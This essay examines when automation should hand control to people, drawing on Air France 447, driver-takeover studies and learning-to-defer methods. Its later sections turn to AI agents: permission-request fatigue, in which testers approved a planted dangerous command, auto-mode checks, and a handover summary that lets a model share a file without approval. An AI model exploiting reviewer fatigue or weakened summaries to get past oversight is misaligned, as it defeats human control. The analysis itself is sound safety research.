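Angle-of-attack sensors can also fail. On 27 November 2008 two of the three on an Airbus A320 stopped moving during a check flight near Perpignan, in southern France. Later in the flight, at low altitude, the crew tested the aircraft's protection against high angles of attack, lost control and crashed into the sea. When two sensors stick at similar values, the aircraft's computers can reject the correct reading from the third, as can happen when two Pitot probes ice up. In December 2012 EASA (2012)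 issued an emergency directive for the A330 and A340 that referred to blocked angle-of-attack probes. Thales' *Clarifications regarding "Angle Of Attack" (AOA) probes* pointed out that EASA wanted airlines to remove the conical plates fitted to the probes and had no objection to the probes themselves. An angle-of-attack display would give pilots information that ice in the Pitot probes could not corrupt, but it would need its own checks.

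The BEA's other cockpit recommendations deal with particular faults in how the displays and warnings behaved that night.

| Part of the cockpit | What the BEA wanted EASA to examine | Problem on flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight director after a failure | Whether a pilot should have to switch it back on | The crossbars returned by themselves, in modes (guidance targets, such as an altitude or a rate of climb) that the crew probably did not check |
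| Flight director near a stall | Removing the crossbars, or making their orders suitable | Their orders conflicted with lowering the nose |
| Airspeed conflict | A dedicated warning when the computers detect it | Messages listed the effects on each system |
| Approach to a stall | A visual signal to go with the sound | The sound was the only unambiguous sign |
| Stall warning at very low speed | The conditions in which it works | It stopped below 60 knots |

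All five recommendations are for a review, a study or a decision about conditions, so EASA could have complied with each without changing any aircraft.

The recommendation about the 60-knot limit met some resistance. The unnamed source told FlightGlobal that crews must react to the first stall warning, and that what happened after the warning stopped was far outside the range in which airliners are meant to fly. The first point is right, and it is a good reason to put training crews to respond to the first warning ahead of fixing the warning itself, but a much weaker reason to leave the warning as it was. The Captain came back just as the alarm stopped, and he needed to know that the aircraft was stalled, however it had got there.

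Before the accident, Airbus offered a partial solution to the loss of airspeed readings. Its backup speed scale replaces the normal speed display with coloured bands calculated from the angle of attack, and the pilot adjusts pitch to keep a pointer in the green band. The scale was optional on the A330 and standard on the larger A380. On the A330, though, pilots have to switch off all three ADRs to see it, and Airbus's procedure allows its use only below 25,000 ft.

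The backup scale would not have helped the crew of flight 447 at the start, when they were 10,000 ft above that limit. They would also have had to recognise the failure before they could use the display. The scale is therefore most useful to a crew that has got through the first few minutes and has to descend and land.

The A350, a newer Airbus design, can detect that its speed readings are unreliable and display a backup speed without waiting for the pilots to diagnose the problem. Airbus has developed a comparable function for the A320 and A330. This comes closest to what the BEA wanted from a dedicated warning. Such equipment can depend on an aircraft's age and on what its airline ordered, so two A330s may give their pilots quite different help.

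### Holding, stepping down or warning first

With all of these changes, the autopilot still disconnects and hands control to the crew as soon as the flight computers reject the airspeed readings. Several proposals would change this handover.

Control engineers have a name for what they want when one controller replaces another: bumpless transfer. Suppose controller A is moving a control surface and controller B is about to take over at time t₀. If u is the command each one sends, the engineers arrange that

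u_B(t₀) = u_A(t₀)

so the surface doesn't jump when they switch. They can do this between two computers by loading B with suitable starting values before the switch. Nobody can load a pilot with starting values. A person needs a little time to learn where the controls are, what the aircraft is doing and what was about to happen.

By this measure, flight 447's handover was uneven. There was little discontinuity in pitch, because the A330 roughly held its flight path with the stick centred. In roll, the aircraft was already banking and its response to the stick had changed. The biggest discontinuity was in what the pilots knew, because within a second they went from watching a normal cruise to flying an aircraft with a fault nobody had identified.

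In the simplest proposal, the autopilot would stop using airspeed and hold the wings level and the pitch and thrust constant for a short fixed time, while alerting the pilots to what had failed and when they would have to take over. The inertial units supply all the data this needs. The BEA's simulation of the flight without pilot inputs is encouraging, because the main change was a gradual roll, which the hold would stop. The hold would also carry out the first steps of the unreliable-airspeed procedure without relying on the crew to remember them.

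The main objection is that a hold can preserve a bad situation, as thrust lock did on flight 447 when it kept the engines well below the setting needed for level flight.

With the wings level, the angle of attack is the pitch angle minus the angle of the flight path above the horizon. If the pitch stays fixed and the thrust is too low, the aircraft starts to sink, and each degree that its path tilts downward adds a degree to the angle of attack. In cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the stall warning. At Mach 0.8, a path 1.5 degrees below the horizon is a modest descent of roughly 1,200 ft a minute. A good pitch hold would therefore have to set thrust to a known safe value, and it would have to stay off if the aircraft was already too steeply banked, too slow or climbing too fast. Without a trusted airspeed, it would be hard to tell whether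 the aircraft was too slow, though the angle of attack could help.

A hold can also hide the problem, as the autopilot of Air Algérie 5017 did for more than five minutes. A short hold that begins with an alarm and ends at a stated time is much safer, but pilots who have seen ten such alarms clear on their own may respond more slowly to the eleventh. Ice could also last longer than the hold, since the recorded speed on the earlier flight was invalid for over three minutes. The pilots would then have to take over, but they would have had time to find the page with the right pitch and thrust.

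The automation could also give up its tasks in steps. On flight 447 this happened by accident. Steering went first and thrust about three seconds later, and the order depended on which probes had iced. A designer could choose the order instead. The automation might hand over thrust first, because a pilot can set the levers and leave them, while it continues to keep the wings level until last.

A sequence of partial handovers would give pilots several more states to understand when they have no attention to spare. The BEA already lists the difficulty of recognising alternate law among the possible reasons the crew did not act on the stall warning, and it doubts that they noticed the flight director changing modes.

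A warning before the automation hands back control works well when trouble builds up slowly. On flight 447, the first two probes failed almost together, so there was nothing to warn of until the data were already bad. To give pilots notice in such a case, designers need either an earlier sign of ice, such as an odd rise in measured temperature, or a way to keep the aircraft steady while the warning sounds. An early "ice crystals possible" message would give a pilot time to put a hand near the stick and look up the pitch and thrust settings. But it would also sound on many flights where nothing followed, and pilots learn to ignore warnings like that.

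### Experiments with shared control

A few researchers have tested whether the timing of a handover matters. In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) argue that an autopilot that disconnects when it can no longer cope may bring the pilot back at the worst possible time. They group the alternatives into three types, in which the pilot takes over completely, supervises an autopilot that stays connected, or acts on the same controls together with it. They tested the first two.

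Their measure of trouble is the aircraft's remaining capacity to manoeuvre. If a control surface can move by at most u_max and the present command is u, the remaining capacity is

c = 1 − |u| / u_max

so a surface that can move 30 degrees and has already moved 24 has a capacity of 0.2 left. The computer learns how this quantity normally varies. It then alerts the pilot when the rate of change is more than three standard deviations away from its usual average, after some smoothing to imitate human perception.

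In the first experiment, 15 people, one of them a pilot and most of the others students, used a joystick to keep a dot inside a moving circle on a laptop screen. The dot stood for the aircraft's nose. An autopilot did the tracking at first. Then the simulated aircraft suddenly became more sluggish, with an extra delay of 0.2 seconds, and a sound signalled the subject to take over. Each person did this with three different alert times.

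The researchers measured how bumpy the transfer was by taking the root-mean-square tracking error in the ten seconds after the fault and subtracting the error in the ten seconds before it. A lower number means a smoother transfer.

| When the alert sounded | Delay after the fault | Subject in control after | Transfer bump | Tracking error after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 s | 1.0 s | 82 | 354 |
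| When remaining capacity changed abnormally | 1.1 s | 2.1 s | 26 | 348 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 6.6 s | 216 | 383 |

The autopilot alone had a tracking error of 478. On these figures, a person did better than the failing autopilot at all three alert times, and the best time to alert them was slightly after the fault. The late alert scored badly partly because the autopilot was still flying for 6.6 of the ten seconds measured, so the score includes the autopilot's errors.

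The capacity-based alert's advantage over the immediate one is also narrower than the first comparison suggests. It is large in the first ten seconds, but over the rest of the run the errors of 348 and 354 differ by less than their statistical uncertainty of about 15. With a milder fault and only three subjects, there was no real difference between the bumps, which were 209 for the immediate alert, 203 for the capacity-based one and 196 for the late one. The paper describes the work as a first step and calls for larger studies with more pilots and realistic simulators.

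In the second experiment the autopilot never disconnected. Ten of the same subjects supervised a simulated F-16 fighter whose control surfaces twice lost most of their effectiveness. They used a lever to set how far the autopilot relaxed its targets to keep some control capacity in reserve. On a scale where 1 marks the edge of a safety buffer, supervised flights kept an average capacity of 1.16, while three autopilots working alone kept between 0.81 and 0.92.

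A coloured line on the screen showed these subjects how severe each failure was, and they had practised the best setting for each severity beforehand. The crew of flight 447 had no such line. The experiment shows fairly well that a person who has been told what is wrong can improve an autopilot's performance without taking over from it. That supports naming the fault on the display at least as much as it supports sharing control.

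The trigger would also have been wrong for flight 447. In both experiments the aircraft had become harder to control. The A330's problem was that its computers had lost a measurement, and in most respects it was as controllable as before. An alert based on remaining control capacity would probably not have gone off while the probes iced over. The idea that does apply is the second design, in which the automation keeps the tasks it can still do safely and asks the pilot for a judgement about the rest.

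### One pilot in the cockpit during cruise

Aircraft manufacturers and regulators have considered letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests, so that long flights could do without a third or fourth pilot. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. It would make handovers harder, because if the automation disconnected, one person would have to fly, diagnose the fault, and wake a colleague.

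Flight 447 gives a rough idea of how much help a resting pilot can provide. The Captain came back about 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already deeply stalled. He had left the cockpit less than ten minutes earlier and was probably easier to rouse than someone in deep sleep, who can stay groggy for many minutes. One of the two pilots at the controls could also call him while the other flew.

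A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, flights with one pilot at the controls while the other rests could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included sleepiness after waking and the loss of a second person to catch mistakes. A more capable cockpit might change that conclusion, for example one that held the aircraft steady until the second pilot had arrived and understood the problem. On the timing of flight 447, the hold would have to last well over a minute and a half. That is far longer than a pause to let an alert pilot take the stick, and any error in the hold would have much more time to grow.

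## When handing over is the right decision, for aircraft and for AI agents

An automated system should hand a task to a person when the person is likely to do less harm with it than the system would. Suppose L_M(x) is the expected loss if the machine carries on in situation x, and L_P(x) is the expected loss if a person takes over. The machine should hand over when

L_P(x) < L_M(x)

Loss can be any measure of how bad a result is, and the expected loss is its average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a crash is the only result that matters, the expected loss is the probability of a crash.

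The A330's computers evaluated only one side of this inequality. They disconnected the autopilot because the airspeed data had become unreliable, but their logic did not estimate how the crew would cope. Airbus had assumed that trained crews would follow the procedure.

### How a machine can learn when to defer

Machine-learning researchers have built this rule into the training of models that make judgements, for example about medical scans. They say a model "defers" when it passes a case to a person. In the simplest version, the model defers whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of who will receive the case. In 2018 Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which the model also takes into account how that person is likely to decide.

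Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out a way to train such a model from samples of an expert's past decisions. Each training case x comes with the correct answer y and the expert's decision m. The system learns a classifier, which gives answers, and a rejector, which chooses whether to pass the case on. It makes a mistake if it keeps a case and gets it wrong, or if it passes the case on and the expert gets it wrong. The best policy is then to defer when

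P(m = y | x) > max_k P(y = k | x)

The left side is the chance that the expert is right about a case like x, and the right side is the chance that the model's best answer is right. If a radiologist is right about 90% of similar scans and the model's best answer has an 80% chance of being right, the model should pass the scan to the radiologist.

It is hard to train a model directly on a count of mistakes, because a tiny adjustment usually leaves the count unchanged and gives no hint about which direction is better. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth formula. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, convert the model's scores for all the answers into shares s that add up to 1, and minimise

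−log(s_y) − [m = y] · log(s_defer)

The bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for favouring the correct answer, and the second rewards it for deferring, but only when the expert was right. The formula is "consistent", meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising mistakes directly.

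The weak point is the data on the expert's decisions, which typically comes from people working under ordinary conditions, with the file in front of them and time to read it. The model learns how often these people are wrong, then applies that error rate to someone who may have been handed a case without warning.

Later research has relaxed some of the original assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers advice that depends on the expert. Other researchers have worked on sharing cases among several experts and controlling each expert's workload. Methods like these could probably also represent a person's readiness, given the data.

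Flight 447 shows that a person's expected loss depends on the handover as well as the case x. The rule therefore needs L_P(x, z), where z covers the time available, the information the person receives and how recently they have practised. Two crews with the same iced probes face the same x, but z is very different if one crew practised the failure in a simulator last month and the other has never met it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation itself worsens z, because it takes away the practice an operator needs when it fails.

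L_P(x, z) is hard to estimate because the training data would have to include handovers to unprepared people and their outcomes. Aviation has a few dozen such cases for this failure. The machine's side of the inequality is also hard to estimate. An A330 computer that receives three conflicting airspeeds cannot calculate the probability of a crash if it keeps control, and if two iced probes give the same false speed, it has no reason to defer.

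### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An automated system has developed a fault. If it continues, the chance of disaster is 0.05. If it hands over to a ready person, who knows what has failed and has practised the response, the chance is 0.001. If it hands over to an unready person, the chance is 0.2.

A designer who has only measured ready people will compare 0.001 with 0.05 and make the system hand over every time. But if p is the probability that the person is ready, the risk of handing over is

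0.001 · p + 0.2 · (1 − p) = 0.2 − 0.199 · p

This is lower than 0.05 only if p is greater than 0.15 / 0.199, or about 0.75. If the person is equally likely to be ready or unready, the risk of handing over is about 0.10, twice the machine's risk, even though a ready person is fifty times safer than the machine.

The worse the machine is, the less certain the person's readiness has to be:

| Risk if the machine continues (invented) | Readiness needed before handing over is better |
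|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 |

The threshold depends much more on the unready person's risk than on the ready person's. Raising the ready person's risk tenfold, to 0.01, moves the threshold only from 0.75 to 0.79, while halving the unready person's risk, to 0.1, lowers it to 0.51. Designers are therefore least likely to have the number that matters most, the unready person's risk. A study of experts at their best measures the ready person's risk, which matters least here.

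The system may also have a third option, such as a short hold like one that could have kept flight 447's wings level. Suppose the hold's total risk is 0.01, including the risk of a later handover to someone who has had time to prepare. An immediate handover is then better only if its risk is below 0.01, instead of 0.05, so p must be greater than 0.19 / 0.199, or about 0.95.

This comparison favors the hold because it assumes that the person uses the time well. If the hold adds a risk of 0.01 and the person may still be unready when it ends, it is worth having only if it raises the chance of readiness by at least about five percentage points. That is a small improvement, but pilots who spent the hold reading a list of affected systems might not achieve it.

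These figures are not estimates for the A330. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise kept control without using the procedure, so the real risk of handing over to an imperfectly prepared crew must have been far below 0.2.

### What drivers need before they can take over

The best measurements of handovers come from automated driving, where researchers can safely interrupt hundreds of people in a simulator. They usually measure takeover time, from the alert (or the hazard itself) until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

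Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
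|---|---|
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster |
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |

The effects of anticipation, closed eyes and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. In the last row, drivers who have more time take over more slowly because they use it to check the mirrors and adjust their position, so a slow takeover doesn't mean that the driver is struggling.

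A single earlier takeover made drivers a full second faster. The overall average is probably too low for a surprised driver, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition, which gave them practice. The averages also left out people who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues concluded that preparing and training drivers would probably do more good than inventing new kinds of alert.

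Estimates of how much an alert shortens takeover time vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found that an alert saved 0.58 seconds compared with no alert. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, gives a reduction of 64.7%, which would be well over a second on typical times.

However, speed is a poor measure of readiness. In some of the studies, drivers who had little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard. The pilot flying on flight 447 would have scored well on takeover time, since his nose-up inputs had already triggered the stall warning about six seconds after the autopilot disconnected. His aircraft stalled, as did AirAsia 8501, where nobody touched a stick for nine seconds.

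Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and tried to work out how much time a driver should get. They define

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

where the buffer is the extra time a driver needs to do something sensible after the first input. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of the budget therefore goes on what happens after the driver has taken the controls, which takeover time does not measure.

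They also found that more time helps only up to a point. If the request comes very early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm, and the results get worse again. No fixed amount of time suits everyone, so they propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. The relationship is only qualitative so far, and a car that predicts wrongly would give the slowest drivers too little time.

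Some production cars fall far short of this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two vehicles that drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their automation. One vehicle's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other's came an average of 0.47 seconds before. The study compares these times with Zhang and colleagues' figure of 2.72 seconds, which it calls the minimum for a safe takeover. That figure is actually the average time to a driver's first input, so the shortfall is probably larger than the comparison suggests.

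Sleep is the clearest example of how drivers can take over about as quickly but drive worse. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, let 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before fall asleep in a moving simulator, then woke them with a 30-second warning to take over. Those who woke from deeper sleep made more driving errors, although their takeover times were not clearly longer. Their heart rates rose while their brain activity still showed the slow waves of sleep, so they were both stressed and half asleep.

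The time people need to recover after waking matters for the proposal to have one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests. Aviation guidelines recommend 15 to 20 minutes between a nap and a return to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, the first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured. The report on the incident attributed it mainly to the after-effects of sleep.

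### When AI agents stop and ask

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Agents often hand work to people, and most of the data on these handovers come from the companies that sell the agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. The increase on complex tasks is encouraging, since a good deferral rule would hand over more cases when tasks are harder. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may be asking unnecessary questions. Showing that the stops were well chosen would require knowing what would have happened if the agent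 had carried on.

The agent's most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. In these cases the person is often the only one who has the answer, so the rule is easy to satisfy. A user who has been paying little attention still knows which of two designs they prefer. The handover on flight 447 was different because the crew did not have the missing airspeed either, and they had to diagnose a fault and fly the aircraft. The common reasons Anthropic lists do not include the agent's information becoming unreliable, though a model produced the categories and rarer reasons may not appear.

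### What an agent passes on

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes a protocol for handing a task from a failing agent to a person. A second, supervising agent gives the person the conversation log, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task when the first agent failed. It also provides a readable summary of what the first agent was trying to do, why a handover was necessary and what triggered it. The crew of flight 447 got much less, mainly a list of affected systems.

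Commercial products already pass on part of this package. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables to a human representative, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The paper notes that these examples show only that the information arrives, not that the recipient understands it. An A330 also delivers its fault messages reliably, but that doesn't ensure that the crew understands them.

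The content of the note matters as well. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, gives an example of a note with two parts. One contains facts that software recorded automatically, such as which files changed and which test failed last. The other is the previous agent's account of what it understood, what remained uncertain and what to do next. Keeping the two apart is a good idea because an agent that has just failed may have misunderstood the problem, and its summary will then confidently repeat the misunderstanding.

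The study compares this note with a raw record of everything the previous agent did and with no history at all. The Captain of flight 447 was close to the last case when he returned to the cockpit, because he knew almost nothing about what had happened while he was away.

A summary can also lose the most important information. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests this with invented office tasks in which something blocks the request, such as a missing approval to share a file. One model reads the full record and identifies the obstacle, another writes the handover note, and a third chooses what to do from the note without seeing the full policy. If the note turns "requires approval" into "approval may be advisable", the third model could share the file without approval. A busy person who reads only the summary could make the same mistake.

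*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) compares how six models continue the same recorded tasks from different kinds of context. The recent transcript, the prose summary and the structured list of facts and remaining work are matched for length, so any difference between them comes from the kind of information, not the amount. The design is good and would be worth repeating with people.

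In all three experiments, another model receives the work. Equivalent tests of how well people resume an agent's unfinished work are hard to find, and results from models may not carry over. A person may skim or not open a long transcript that a model reads in seconds. The best note for a person is probably shorter, with the fault and the next decision at the top.

### Whether frequent requests dull attention

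Many agents ask permission before each action, so the person makes dozens or hundreds of small decisions in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after fifty or more other requests.

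There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic published them to justify asking people less often, and the testers had no real project to lose. People who got through more than fifty requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition. But 17% is already very low, and the testers could have stopped the command just by reading it. Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness.

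If the decline is real, every request makes the person slightly worse at answering the next one, and the deferral rule has to account for that. As a rough calculation with the experiment's figures, suppose an agent that asks about everything reaches the dangerous action late in the session, when the person catches 5% of such actions. A more selective agent asks so rarely that the person still catches 17%, but it asks about the dangerous action only with probability s. It does better when 0.17 · s is greater than 0.05, or when s is above about 0.29. An agent that fails to ask about most of the dangerous actions could therefore be a little safer than one that asks about all of them, though both would let most of them through.

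The kind of question probably matters too. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also give the person something to think about and arrive before the work begins.

Asking the user less often can leave them unprepared to take over. In Anthropic's auto mode, an automatic check approves or blocks each action, and the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to start judging commands again when the agent is having the most trouble, possibly after judging none for a while. Someone in that state is "out of the loop", meaning that they have been watching automation and have lost track of the situation or lost the practice needed to take over.

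The problem grows when one person supervises several agents. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones. The pilots could follow the situation with about 5 to 10 drones. Beyond that, they stopped monitoring the fleet and mostly reacted to alerts. Six people are too few to establish a limit, and the results may not apply to coding agents. Still, a person who only reacts to alerts is likely to receive each handover without knowing what led to it.

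### Pausing changes the calculation

The obvious objection to comparing an AI agent with an A330 is that the agent can usually stop. An aircraft has to keep flying while the crew works out what is wrong, whereas a coding agent can stop halfway through writing a function and leave the file unfinished for days.

In the worked example, this is a hold with almost no risk. If the risk of holding, including the later handover, is 0.001, an immediate handover can never be better, even to a person who is certainly ready. An unprepared person delays the task but doesn't make it less safe. For most agent tasks, the lesson of flight 447 is therefore simply to stop, explain and wait.

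Automated cars fall in between. The simulated car in Tomzig and colleagues' experiment stopped if the driver had not taken over within 30 seconds. Stopping is reasonable on an empty country road but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

Some agent tasks are much more like flying an aircraft. An agent moving a shop's customer records from an old database to a new one might stop after 60% of them. The shop's website is still taking orders, and some of them now go to the wrong place. The damage grows until someone finishes the move or reverses it, and the person who gets the agent's message has to work out which records are where.

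Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface appear irreversible. This is reassuring about single actions, but it is little evidence about half-finished work, because the company could examine actions only one at a time and could not reconstruct the sequences they belonged to. Each step of the database move, for example, is reversible when taken alone.

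Deadlines have a similar effect. Anthropic's sample included agents that traded cryptocurrency and others that responded to fire emergencies, although the company could not tell how many of these were simulations. In such tasks, risk grows with each minute the agent waits. If a minute adds 0.001 to the risk in the worked example, waiting another minute is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the person is ready by more than half a percentage point. When the person is asleep or in a meeting, waiting adds risk without making them more ready. The agent should then finish the step itself, if its own risk is low enough, or undo it.

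Designers of agents have a big advantage over designers of aircraft because they can often choose when the handover happens. Ice blocked the A330's probes without warning. An agent that is about to move a database can ask for the missing permission before it changes any records, while waiting still does no harm. It can also work in stages that either finish completely or leave everything unchanged, as database engineers have done for decades, and stop only between stages. Neither precaution helps if the agent discovers in the middle of a stage that its information was wrong. It then needs a tested way to restore everything, and a person who has used that method before.
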